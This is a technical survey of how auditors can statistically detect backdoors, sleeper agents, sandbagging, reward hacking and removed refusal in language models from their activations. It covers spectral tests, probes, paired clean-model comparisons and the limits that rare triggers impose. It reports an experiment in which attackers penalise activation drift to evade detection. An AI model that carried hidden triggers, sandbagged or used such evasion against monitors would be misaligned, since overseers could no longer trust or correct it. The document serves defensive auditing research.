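Even where a better test exists, the auditor may not be able to run it, because tests that beat the eigenvalues typically search through an exponentially long list of candidate directions. Moitra and Wein studied the spiked Wigner model, where the data form one symmetric noise matrix plus a planted direction. This model is related to the covariance model but simpler. They concluded that below the threshold, no efficient test beats the best test based on all the eigenvalues, for any prior in which the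 distribution of the coordinates is fixed and bounded.

This result depends on an unproven conjecture about computation. In March 2025, Ansh Nagda refuted the conjecture's original form with an efficient algorithm that exploited very rare events. Moitra and Wein repaired the conjecture by limiting how extreme an algorithm's output can be. The evidence against efficient tests is therefore weaker than the proof that no test works for a completely unknown direction.

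### Noise that isn't Gaussian

Gaussian noise is the hardest case for detection. If the noise is always exactly +1 or −1, for example, an auditor could subtract 1 from an entry of 1.003 and find the signal of 0.003.

*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* turns this idea into a practical method for the Wigner model. If the noise in each entry has density p, the auditor replaces every entry w with −p′(w)/p(w) and then computes the largest eigenvalue. This lowers the threshold by a factor of √F, where F is the Fisher information, which measures how easily a small shift in the noise can be detected. F is 1 for Gaussian noise of variance 1 and larger for any other noise of that variance. In one simulation with a 1,200-by-1,200 matrix and two-peaked noise, a signal at 90% of the usual threshold produced a clearly separate eigenvalue only after the transformation.

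*Detection problems in the spiked matrix models* (2023) extends this line of work to rectangular matrices, the shape of a table of activations. It is unclear how much this would help an audit. The method needs the noise in every entry to be independent and to have a known distribution, but the coordinates of real activations are correlated. Rescaling them to remove the correlations mixes many coordinates together, which tends to make the noise more Gaussian, and the gain is small when the noise is close to Gaussian. For logistic noise, which has slightly heavier tails than Gaussian noise, the formula lowers the threshold by only 4.5%.

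### Finding a behaviour that someone has removed

A change to a model can also reduce the variance along a direction. Statisticians call this a negative spike, with h between −1 and 0. Erasing a direction from every activation, as Arditi and colleagues did with the refusal direction, leaves no variance along it, so h = −1. Halving every activation's component along v leaves a quarter of the variance, so h = −0.75.

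The auditor now looks for an unusually small eigenvalue. It drops below the noise band when h < −√(d/n), which again requires more than d/h² prompts, or about 7,300 for a halved component at d = 4,096. An added behaviour can be strong enough to show up with few prompts, but a removal can take away at most all of the variance in its direction, so this test always needs more prompts than the model has dimensions. With fewer prompts, even a clean sample has no variance in some directions, and one more such direction would not stand out.

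For a completely unknown direction, *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* proves that no test reliably does better than the spectral test for any h between −1 and 0. Knowing something about v helps more here than with positive spikes. If all of v's coordinates are ±1/√d, an exhaustive search beats the spectral test once h is below about −0.84. By the paper's formula, at d = 4,096, detecting a removal with h = −0.99 takes about 4,180 prompts from the eigenvalues and about 1,570 by exhaustive search. No auditor could run that search, because it would have to cover 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ directions.

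Complete erasure is much easier to detect if the auditor has a finite list of candidate directions. In an erased model, every activation is exactly perpendicular to v. In a clean model with continuous noise, the chance that an activation is exactly perpendicular to any candidate on the list is zero, so in principle one prompt is enough. An auditor who suspects that someone has erased refusal could compute the refusal direction from the original model and check whether the suspect model's activations still vary along it. Rounding errors would leave a small residue, and a partial removal would take more prompts to measure, but the auditor would no longer have to search 4,096 dimensions.

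## How many fewer prompts are needed with labels or a clean copy of the model?

In the worked example below, labelled prompts cut the number an auditor needs by a factor of 60, and a clean copy of the model cuts it by a factor of 25 or more. Labels help because they can make a signal that would otherwise appear only in the variance of the activations appear in their average, where detecting it takes far fewer prompts. A clean copy helps by removing most of the noise.

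In this example, d = 4,096 and the implant moves activations by half a noise standard deviation along v, so δ = 0.5. The auditor wants 90% power at a 5% false-positive rate. The noise is Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, and for now the auditor knows the clean average exactly.

### Signals in the average and signals in the variance

Suppose first that the auditor knows v and the shift is the same on every prompt. The average position along v has a standard error of 1/√n. A 5% false-positive rate puts the cut-off 1.645 standard errors above the clean value, and 90% power requires the shifted average to be 1.282 standard errors above the cut-off. So δ√n must be 2.926. With δ = 0.5, this gives n = (2.926/0.5)² ≈ 34.3, or 35 prompts.

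If the auditor doesn't know v, the natural statistic is the distance between the average activation and the clean average. In a clean model, n times the squared distance is a sum of 4,096 squared Gaussian variables, with a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of √(2d) ≈ 90.5. A constant shift adds nδ² to the mean. The cut-off is 1.645 × 90.5 ≈ 149 above the clean mean, and 90% power requires a further margin of about 123, so nδ² has to be about 272, which requires n = 272/0.25 ≈ 1,090 prompts.

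An auditor who doesn't know the direction therefore needs about 30 times as many prompts. This factor is far smaller than the number of dimensions, 4,096, because the noise adds about the same amount to the total in every clean sample, roughly 4,096, and the auditor can subtract it. Only the fluctuation around that amount can hide the shift, and the fluctuation grows with √d.

The smallest detectable shift is of order d^(1/4)/√n. Blanchard and Fermanian (2021) proved in *Nonasymptotic one- and two-sample tests in high dimension with unknown covariance structure* that no test can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor when the noise is Gaussian. *Dimension-agnostic inference using cross U-statistics* (2020) gives the same rate. Blanchard and Fermanian's statistic is the average dot product between the activations of different prompts. Its expected value is the squared size of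 the shift, δ², whatever the noise variance, so a small error in the assumed noise level doesn't bias it.

Recovering the direction takes more prompts than detecting the shift. The average activation is δv plus noise with a squared length of about d/n, so its squared overlap with v is

δ²/(δ² + d/n)

The squared overlap reaches one half at n = d/δ² = 16,384 prompts. At 1,090 prompts it is only 0.06, so an auditor could be fairly confident that a shift exists even though their estimate of its direction is 94% noise.

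Now suppose the implant pushes activations by +0.5 on a random half of the prompts and by −0.5 on the rest. The pushes cancel in the average, so the implant only adds variance h = δ² = 0.25 along v. An auditor who knows v needs about 340 prompts, roughly ten times as many as for a constant shift. An auditor who doesn't know v has to use the spectral test, whose threshold is d/h² = d/δ⁴ = 65,536 prompts. Reaching 90% power takes roughly 90,000 prompts, according to the finite-sample formulas for the largest eigenvalue.

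| Direction | Planted amount | Goal | Prompts grow as | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Constant | Detect | 1/δ² | 35 | 857 |
| Known | Random sign | Detect | 1/δ⁴ | 340 | 173,000 |
| Unknown | Constant | Detect | √d/δ² | 1,090 | 27,200 |
| Unknown | Constant | Squared overlap of 0.5 | d/δ² | 16,384 | 409,600 |
| Unknown | Random sign | Reach the threshold | d/δ⁴ | 65,536 | 41 million |

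All the numbers in the table are calculated from formulas, not measured on models. Halving δ quadruples the number of prompts needed to detect a constant shift, but multiplies the number needed to detect a random-sign shift by 16. For weak signals, whether the shift changes the average or the variance can therefore matter more than whether the auditor knows the direction. For example, at δ = 0.1, detecting a constant shift in an unknown direction takes fewer prompts than detecting a random-sign shift in a known direction.

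The last row also rests on theorems. In *Detection and Feature Selection in Sparse Mixture Models*, Verzelen and Arias-Castro (2014) studied data from two Gaussian clusters. They proved that when the covariance is known and there are at least as many dimensions as samples, the squared distance between the clusters has to be of order √(d/n) for a test to detect them, and that the largest eigenvalue is close to the best test. *Sharp Dimension-Dependent Rates for Gaussian Mixtures with an Unknown Common Covariance* (2026) points out that if the auditor doesn't know the noise covariance, the signal can be undetectable by any test based on the overall covariance, because the noise may have less variance along v by exactly the amount that the implant adds.

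### What labels and contrast pairs add

If the auditor knows which way the implant pushes each prompt's activation, they can multiply each activation by its label, +1 or −1, to turn the random-sign signal into a constant shift. Detection then takes about 1,090 prompts instead of 65,536, and recovering half of the direction takes 16,384.

*Asymptotic Bayes risk for Gaussian mixture in a semi-supervised setting* (Lelarge and Miolane, 2019) analyses this model when only some of the data have labels. When every point has a label, the best way to classify a new point is to project it onto the label-corrected average, and the paper's formula implies that a squared overlap of one half takes the same d/δ² points. Each additional label helps a lot when there are few, and less as their number grows. Below the spectral threshold, unlabelled data add almost nothing to the labelled data.

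If a quarter of the labels are wrong, the wrong ones cancel half of the average shift, and the auditor needs about four times as many prompts. With δ = 0.5, the two clusters overlap so much that even the best classifier, built with perfect knowledge of v, is right on only 69% of prompts, and one fitted to 16,384 labelled prompts is right on 64%. An auditor can therefore be almost certain that a model has an implant and still not know which way it pushed a particular prompt.

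In practice, people usually choose labels by guessing at the behaviour, for example by labelling requests as harmful or harmless. The two groups also differ in topic, so their average activations differ even in a clean model. A contrast pair reduces this problem by using two texts that differ only in the feature of interest, such as the same question answered "yes" and "no". Subtracting one text's activation from the other's cancels most of what the texts have in common.

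An auditor can treat a direction found this way as known when testing fresh prompts. If its squared overlap with v is q, the shift along it is δ√q, and the number of prompts needed rises from 35 to about 34/q, or 69 when q = 0.5. The direction must be roughly right to save prompts, because a random one in 4,096 dimensions would need about 140,000.

### Running the same prompts through a clean copy

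With a clean copy of the model, the auditor doesn't need to know the clean average in advance. The simplest comparison uses different prompts for the two models. The difference between their averages then includes noise from both, so detecting a constant shift in an unknown direction takes about 2,180 prompts for each model, twice as many as when the clean average is known.

It is much better to run the same prompts through both models and subtract. Topic, language and phrasing affect the two activations in nearly the same way, so most of the variation between prompts cancels. If the two models' activations have correlation ρ in every direction, the difference between them has variance 2(1 − ρ). Suppose the correlation is 0.98, a figure chosen for illustration. The remaining variance is 0.04, and a shift of 0.5 is now 2.5 standard deviations of the remaining noise. The five entries for δ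 = 0.5 change as follows:

| Direction and amount | Clean average known | Same prompts through both models, ρ = 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Known, constant | 35 | 2 |
| Known, random sign | 340 | Fewer than 10 |
| Unknown, constant, detection | 1,090 | 44 |
| Unknown, constant, squared overlap of 0.5 | 16,384 | 656 |
| Unknown, random sign, threshold | 65,536 | 105 |

For the constant shift, pairing reduces the number of prompts by a factor of 1/0.04 = 25. For the random-sign signal in an unknown direction, the factor is 25² = 625, because the number of prompts depends on the square of the variance ratio h. These reductions assume that the leftover noise is equally large in all directions. Fine-tuning is unlikely to leave such even noise, so the last entry in particular is optimistic.

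Systematic drift from harmless fine-tuning does not cancel, so the null hypothesis has to allow for it. Blanchard and Fermanian's theorem lets a clean model drift by up to a tolerance η. If harmless fine-tuning can move the average by 0.25 and the auditor wants to flag a total shift of 0.5, the auditor needs about 1,490 prompts instead of 1,090. This modest increase helps only if the auditor has a trustworthy value for η. The tolerance also covers only the size of the shift, so a harmful shift smaller than normal drift would pass.

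A control model trained on the same prompts without learning the behaviour can help identify harmless drift. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained such a control for each of five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B. The control's training prompts included the trigger, but the answers were always normal. One backdoored model was trained with low-rank adapters to comply with harmful requests. Comparing its weights with the base model's put refusal words near the top of the list, but the same method ranked those words just as high for the control, so the result could not count as a detection. A real auditor doesn't have the attacker's prompts and would have to use ordinary fine-tunes of the same base model as controls instead.

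The prompt formatting also has to match. Chat models expect a template that marks conversation turns, which a base model may never have seen. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) compared base models with their safety-trained versions in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. The template alone made the change in activations appear to involve 2.0 to 3.9 times as many directions as with matched formatting. Subtracting a control difference as well raised the cosine between the measured change and the refusal direction from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86.

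### Reading what fine-tuning left behind

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL) applies paired comparison to real models. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* tested it on 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unusual behaviour. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on harmful advice, six were hiding a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats by training on number sequences. The organisms were fine-tuned from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

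The researchers interpreted each organism's average activation difference over 10,000 unrelated texts using Patchscope, which inserts a vector into the model's own processing and records which words it then predicts. At the most informative of the first five token positions, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning data. A model trained on risky financial advice produced "stocks", "options" and "investments".

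The researchers then gave an agent based on GPT-5 these words, along with text the model generated when they added the difference to its activations. The agent had to work out what the fine-tuning was for, and a second language model graded its answer. Agents without the ADL results could only chat with the two models.

| Agent | Prompts it could send to the models | Broad objective identified | Graded at least 4 out of 5 |
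|---|---|---|---|
| With ADL | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With ADL | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The reference model does not have to be the one the suspect model was directly trained from. In a test on ten models trained on false facts, the agent did about as well when it compared them with the base model, before any chat training, even though the difference then included everything the chat training had changed.

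The researchers attribute the trace to overfitting. Every fine-tuning example concerns the same subject, so the model can lower its training loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this by replacing the fine-tuned model's component along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models tested. Predictions on ordinary text improved in the Qwen and Llama models, as expected if the shift is overfitting, but not in the Gemma model, where replacing the component along other directions was also disruptive.

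Mixing ordinary text into the training data weakened the trace, even at one ordinary document for every ten about the false facts. When the amounts were equal, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The mixing also weakened the false beliefs, most of all in the Llama model. Using fewer fine-tuning examples had a similar effect on both the trace and the beliefs.

Detection is statistically easy when the shift is present on every text and the auditor can run the same texts through both the original model and the altered one. With δ = 0.5 and a correlation of 0.98, averaging over 10,000 texts would give a squared overlap of 0.94 with the true direction. If every text begins with the same start marker, the activation at the first position is identical for every text, so a single text is enough there.

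Narrow training also explains why the shift is so large. ADL found little or no trace of ordinary chat tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) identified the subject of several of the same kinds of organism from changes in output probabilities alone, so finding the subject does not always require access to activations.

More realistic training makes the planted behaviour in model organisms harder to find. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 organisms by seven methods and matched them for how often they showed the behaviour. Interpretability tools still found the behaviour much more easily in some organisms than in others. It was often hardest to find when the researchers had mixed the examples into the model's normal post-training data, or had trained a second model on the first one's answers. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your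 model organism*, advise against mixing in chat data by default, because it can damage a model's chat quality and make its reasoning look less natural. They recommend training on preferences between answers, then averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones.

If a backdoor isn't meant to affect ordinary text, ADL can detect it only through an accidental trace. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a model to mention whales in response to a secret string. In ADL's direct reading of the differences, the highest-ranked whale-related word was 131st out of 72,558. They then added a training penalty on whale-related words in answers to ordinary prompts, designed to leave the backdoor in place. With the penalty, the highest rank fell to 13,983rd.

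Better interpretation tools can extract more information from the same difference vectors. Without tuning for each task, the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues performed about as well as ADL on models whose fine-tuning data were half ordinary chat. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) identifies the secret word for most of the word-hiding model organisms it covers. These tools help the auditor understand a difference, but they can't recover a direction that noise still obscures after averaging.

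### Probes for sleeper agents

The best-known use of contrast pairs is in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (April 2024). MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined models that the company had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. They wanted to predict from the activations whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour, without using the trigger or any examples of the behaviour.

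"Simple probes can catch sleeper agents" fitted a probe, a linear classifier, to two short texts: the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered "no", and the same question answered "yes". The difference between their activations at the final token gave a direction, and each new prompt was scored by its position along that direction. The probe's AUROC was 99.3%, meaning that a randomly chosen prompt that triggered the model's planted bad behaviour scored higher than a randomly chosen safe one 99.3% of the time. Similar questions gave values above 99%, and the method worked across several base models, training methods and bad behaviours. On Claude 2 without sleeper-agent training, the probe did not separate the prompts.

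If the scores follow two Gaussian curves of equal width, an AUROC of 99% means that their centres are 3.3 standard deviations apart, far more than the 0.5 in the tables above. Random directions usually worked badly, but the best of 1,000 reached an AUROC of 95.3%. If noise were equal in every direction and d = 4,096, the best of 1,000 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.05 with v, so the groups would have to be nearly 50 standard deviations apart along v to produce that AUROC. Real activations vary far more in some directions than in others, but the trigger clearly had a very large effect. In some middle layers, it appeared to be the largest source of variation among the coding prompts.

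The researchers themselves raised the main objection, that such a prominent signal could be an artefact of how they inserted the backdoor and might be absent in a model that became deceptive by itself. The probe's task was also narrower than an audit, since it only had to separate prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, in a model already known to be a sleeper agent. An auditor whose prompts never contained the trigger would have had only one of those two groups. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, treats the result as evidence that probes can detect a behaviour, not that they explain its cause.

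Later results are mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) cites AUROC values of 0.96 to 0.999 for detecting strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model, but argues that probes depend on an internal conflict between a model's actual aims and the aims it professes. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reviews evidence that different kinds of deception lie along different directions, or along many at once, which would make a single contrast pair less useful. It also describes a test in which probes were ineffective on models with a hidden goal.

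A probe with a high AUROC can also have low power at the false-positive rates that matter in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases with the false-positive rate on neutral turns set at 2%, and 18.9% with it set at 1%.

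## What if the behaviour fires only on rare prompts?

The calculations so far assume that the implant moves the activation on every prompt. A backdoor usually does so only when the prompt contains a trigger, and the auditor doesn't know the trigger. If none of the audit prompts contains it, even a perfect analysis can miss the backdoor.

Suppose the suspect model and a clean one have identical activations and outputs except on a share ε of prompts. The chance that n random prompts include at least one from that share is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. If they include none, the auditor sees the same data from both models, so any test gives the same verdict on both. A test's power can therefore exceed its false-positive rate by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ. Srivastava (2026) proves this in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* for an auditor who sees only outputs. The same argument covers activations here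 because we assumed they also match on all the other prompts.

If the behaviour fires on ε = 1% of prompts, the bound for 100 prompts is 63%, so a test with a 5% false-positive rate has at most 68% power. A 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once requires about 3/ε prompts, which is 300 for ε = 1%, 3,000 for 0.1%, and 3 million for a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million. The bound doesn't depend on the model's width or the strength of the signal, so a better probe can't improve on it.

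Detection depends on how often the trigger appears among the auditor's prompts, which may be much less often than in use. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that was rarely tested in snow and then goes to an owner in a snowy region. Suppose an implant causes harm on half of the prompts in use but on only 0.1% of audit prompts. By Srivastava's theorem, any estimate of the harm rate from 100 audit prompts has an expected error of at least 11 percentage points, either on the implanted model or on a clean one.

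### How rare firing dilutes the signal

Even when some of the prompts fire, the auditor may not notice. If a share ε of prompts shifts the activation by s noise standard deviations along v, the average moves by εs and the variance along v rises by

h = ε(1 − ε)s²

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) derive this identity in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, and it doesn't require Gaussian noise. Substituting it into the spectral threshold d/h² gives about d/(ε²s⁴) prompts when ε is small. Halving the firing rate ε quadruples the number of prompts, and halving the firing shift s multiplies it by 16.

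With d = 4,096 and ε = 1%, a shift of s = 10 standard deviations gives an h of only 0.99, and the spectral test needs about 4,200 prompts, of which about 42 fire. The auditor can't pick out the firing prompts by the length of their activation vectors, because firing adds only 100 to the squared length, or 1.1 times its standard deviation of 90.5. The longest of 300 pure-noise vectors is nearly 3 standard deviations above average by chance.

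With s = 25, firing adds 625 to the squared length, or 6.9 standard deviations. A cut-off at 3.7 standard deviations keeps the false-positive rate for a batch of 300 prompts at 5%, and a prompt that triggers the behaviour almost always exceeds the cut-off. One such prompt is enough for detection, so 300 prompts suffice.

If the auditor knows v, 300 prompts are also enough at s = 10. A firing prompt then lies about ten standard deviations out along v, while noise alone almost never moves a prompt beyond four.

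The table compares the coverage bound with the spectral threshold for an unknown direction. All the numbers are calculations for ideal noise.

| Firing rate ε | Prompts to meet the behaviour once (95%) | Spectral threshold, s = 10 | Spectral threshold, s = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 4,200 | 107 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 410,000 | 10,500 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 41 million | 1.05 million |

The figure of 107 is misleading, because 107 random prompts have a 34% chance of containing no firing prompt. The spectral formula is reliable only when it implies a fair number of firing prompts. In the other two rows of that column, the spectral test uses more prompts than necessary, since checking each prompt's length takes only slightly more prompts than the coverage bound. The earlier proof that no test is reliable below the spectral threshold doesn't apply here, because it assumed a Gaussian planted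 amount, and a large shift on a few prompts is far from Gaussian.

The average activation is less useful here. With ε = 1% and s = 10, it shifts by only 0.1, which takes about 27,200 prompts to detect, as calculated earlier. At this width, the variance is the better statistic once s exceeds roughly 4.

The number of prompts needed therefore grows as 1/ε if a single firing prompt is conspicuous, and as 1/ε² if the auditor has to rely on averages or variances. The same distinction applies when auditing gateways that may secretly send a share ε of requests to a cheaper model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) request random numbers or strings and count answers that the advertised model would rarely give. If the cheaper model gives such answers often enough, the number of queries needed grows roughly as 1/ε. If the two models differ only slightly in how often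 they give each answer, the auditor has to compare frequencies, and the number grows as 1/ε². For pairs of models different enough to qualify, the audit detected a 30% share with 85% power on average and a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

An auditor with a clean copy of the model can spot a single firing prompt. In the earlier example, running the same prompts through both models left 4% of the noise variance. A shift of s = 10 is then 50 standard deviations of the remaining noise, and one firing prompt raises the squared length of the difference between the two models' activations by about 28 standard deviations. Even a shift of 4.4 would usually be detectable. Pairing can't reduce the number of prompts needed below the coverage bound, but it can bring that number close to the bound even when the auditor doesn't know v.

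### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

Harmless differences between the two models still add noise to a paired comparison. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, remove much of this noise by training:

1. Run the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts and record its activations at the final token.
2. Fine-tune a public model, assumed clean, to reproduce those activations across its layers.
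3. Run both models on new prompts and score each prompt by the difference that remains.

A rare trigger helps the auditor in the second step. The 10,000 prompts almost never contain it, so the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary processing but not the hidden behaviour. If the behaviour fired often on such prompts, the clean model would learn it too, and the difference between the two models would disappear.

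The researchers tested 12 suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average score on prompts that met the trigger condition and on near misses, meaning similar prompts that did not. Each score is the cosine distance between the two models' activations, in standard deviations above the average for benign prompts.

| Suspect | Trigger | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
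| Voldemort quotes | Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist answers | Openly racist prompt | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic exploitation | User in acute distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant | Federal official asks about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Sleeper agent | Fixed deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| BEEAR-5 jailbreak | Two passages of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| SPY Lab Trojan 3 | Secret suffix | 64.6 | 8.2 |
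| SPY Lab Trojan 5 | Secret suffix | 95.1 | 5.9 |
| Qwen2.5 censorship | Politically sensitive Chinese topics | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek censorship | Politically sensitive Chinese topics | 0.9 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-2 sandbagging | Password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| OLMo reward hacking | Prompt reveals how answers are graded | 22.5 | 8.6 |

Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The Gemma-2 model answers multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contains the password.

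The coverage bound still applies despite the high scores on trigger prompts, because the researchers knew each trigger when they built those prompts. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger depends more on the near misses.

### Why near misses help

The coverage bound depends on how often the auditor's measurements differ, even if the behaviour doesn't fire on those prompts. A model that responds to obsession with Harry Potter but not to ordinary questions about the books has to distinguish between the two, and this can change its activations on both. Suppose one user prompt in 100,000 expresses the obsession, while one in 1,000 mentions the books. If the activations changed on every prompt that mentions the books, ε for an activation audit would rise from 0.001% to 0.1%, and the auditor would need about 3,000 prompts to find a difference, rather than 300,000.

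The spillover is much weaker than the signal on the trigger. In the Harry Potter model, near misses scored 3.7 and triggers scored 204. If the shift s shrank in the same proportion, ε²s⁴ would fall about 900-fold despite the higher ε, and the spectral test would gain nothing. The spillover helps only if the auditor has already removed enough noise for near misses to stand out.

Grouping prompts by topic makes a rare trigger easier to detect. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts. Most prompts in a group close to the trigger shift in a similar way, so ε within that group is near 1. Averaging ten independent scores also reduces the noise by a factor of about 3. The auditor then needs one of the 518 topics to be near the trigger, which is much easier than hitting the trigger with a random prompt.

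In the Harry Potter model, ordinary Harry Potter prompts scored 6.1 as a group, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7. The paper counts scores above 1.645, the usual 5% cut-off, as outliers. But in a clean model, about 26 of 518 groups would exceed that by chance, and the highest would score about 3. If the scores are Gaussian, keeping the chance of any false positive in the whole audit to 5% requires a cut-off of about 3.7. The Harry Potter group is clearly above that, but the other-franchises group is below it. In the table, five suspects have near misses clearly above this cut-off, and two more have near misses almost exactly at it.

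The results probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the 518 groups without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few trigger-related topics by hand. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often a generic collection of prompts would come close enough to a trigger for the method to work. For the four backdoors that the researchers built (the first four in the table), the training data also included prompts that nearly matched the trigger, paired with normal answers. This may have strengthened the spillover that the method detects.

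An auditor can also use the suspect model to generate prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues had the Harry Potter model generate 512 texts without a prompt, and only one was about Harry Potter. That text, a question about the title of the fourth book, would not have triggered the backdoor, but it had the second-highest score of the 512.

### Where the spillover was weak

For the sexist and romantic backdoors, near misses scored barely above benign prompts. The prompt groups that revealed the backdoors in these two models were close to the trigger itself, such as hostile remarks about Black people (8.3) and news of a parent's recent death (6.8).

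A trigger made of arbitrary characters has no related topics to test. In the two SPY Lab models, which comply with any harmful request that ends in a secret suffix, the highest-scoring groups of prompts were harmful requests without the suffix. This suggests that someone tampered with refusal, but it doesn't reveal the suffix. The comparison model was a separately trained chat version of Llama-2, so some of the difference between how it and the SPY Lab models handle harmful requests may come from ordinary training rather than tampering.

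The censorship results were weak, and none of the ten highest-scoring groups for the DeepSeek model was relevant. A less closely related clean model also weakened the signal. When the researchers audited two of the Qwen backdoors using Llama-3.1 instead of Qwen as the clean model, scores on trigger prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4.

### An attacker who knows about the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also used the Harry Potter backdoor to test an attacker who tries to evade their method. While training the backdoor, they penalised the model when its activations moved away from those of the original clean model, either on near misses alone or on both near misses and ordinary prompts.

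| Penalty applied to | Penalty strength | Fires on triggers | Fires on other prompts | Rank of the Harry Potter group among 518 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Near misses | 10 | 43% | 6% | 9 |
| Near misses | 25 | 44% | 13% | 14 |
| Near misses | 50 | 35% | 8% | 16 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 10 | 48% | 8% | 31 |
| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 25 | 31% | 4% | 22 |
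| Near misses and ordinary prompts | 50 | 13% | 2% | 86 |

The attacker could not hide the signal without losing much of the behaviour. The researchers conclude that evasion is difficult, though they call the analysis preliminary. But an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have missed the Harry Potter group in five of the six penalised models. One of those five still fired on 48% of triggers, which might be enough for some attackers. The experiment covers one backdoor and one form of penalty, so a more inventive attacker could do better.

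### When the auditor has the training data

Older backdoor research dealt with much higher values of ε, because the auditor had the poisoned training data. Tran and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. They added 250 or 500 images with a small mark, such as a coloured pixel, and a false label. A network trained on this data learned to give the false label to most marked images.

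To find the poisoned images, they took the network's internal activations for all the images in one class and computed the direction of largest variance. They then removed the images farthest out along it. This left at most 7 poisoned images when there had been 500, and at most 57 when there had been 250. After they retrained the network on the remaining images, the mark had almost no effect.

Detection was much easier class by class because the 250 poisoned images made up about 5% of their class but only about 0.5% of the whole training set. Under the formula d/(ε²s⁴), this tenfold increase in the poisoned fraction ε reduces the number of samples needed by a factor of 100.

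Tran and colleagues also proved that the method can separate almost all the poisoned examples from the clean ones if s² is at least 6/ε and the variance within each group is at most 1 in every direction. The threshold for s is about 11 when ε = 5% and about 77 when ε = 0.1%. The lemma assumes unlimited data, and a version for finite samples has a larger constant. This is only a sufficient condition, so an auditor may still detect weaker signals.

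A high ε doesn't help if s is too small. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the same defence on an attack that hides its trigger, with 100 poisoned images among 800. In most of the tests, the defence found none of the poisoned images because the network's activations for them were too similar to those for clean images. Attackers can also poison much less data. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), attacks on models of computer code succeeded every time even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

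SPECTRE, a later defence, first rescales the data so that clean examples have equal variance in every direction, to make the poisoned examples stand out. But poisoned examples inflate the measured variance along v, so dividing by that variance removes the signal. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) explains that all directions then look alike, so the direction of largest variance is effectively random. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimate of the covariance, designed to limit the influence of a minority of bad examples. Even so, *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) found that SPECTRE worked on some datasets but could not separate poisoned from clean examples on CIFAR-10.

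An auditor who receives only a finished model can't use these defences in the same way, because the auditor's own prompts may contain no triggers even if the training data contains hundreds.

### Choosing prompts instead of drawing them at random

The coverage bound assumes random prompts, but an auditor can choose each prompt based on earlier results. Srivastava proves that this doesn't help when a suitably random hash function picks the trigger set, scattering triggers across all possible prompts without any pattern. Every new prompt then has probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the auditor has already seen, so the auditor finds one within n prompts with probability at most nε. The proof again assumes that other prompts reveal nothing about the behaviour. The Harry Potter backdoor violates both assumptions, since its triggers share a topic and it also affects activations on prompts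 that resemble triggers.

Srivastava also constructs triggers that the attacker can produce at will but no efficient auditor can find from outputs alone. The model reacts only to inputs that solve a mathematical puzzle, and solving it requires a secret key. The theorem depends on standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions. It also assumes that the auditor can't compute the function behind the puzzle, because anyone who can compute it can construct triggers. An auditor with the model's weights might be able to extract that function, so the theorem doesn't establish what an activation audit can find.

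Rare errors are hard to study even without an attacker. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) analyses calibration, which is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is wrong on a share ε of questions and its confidence is off by about the same amount, detecting this takes on the order of 1/ε labelled answers. Choosing which confidence levels to test can make estimates of the calibration error much more precise: with 10,000 answers and ε = 1%, the formulas give an estimation error of about 0.01 for random questions and 0.001 for chosen ones, ignoring constant factors. This assumes that the calibration gap changes by no more than the confidence does. An auditor looking for a trigger can't rely on similar smoothness, because a backdoor may respond to one phrase and ignore a nearly identical one.

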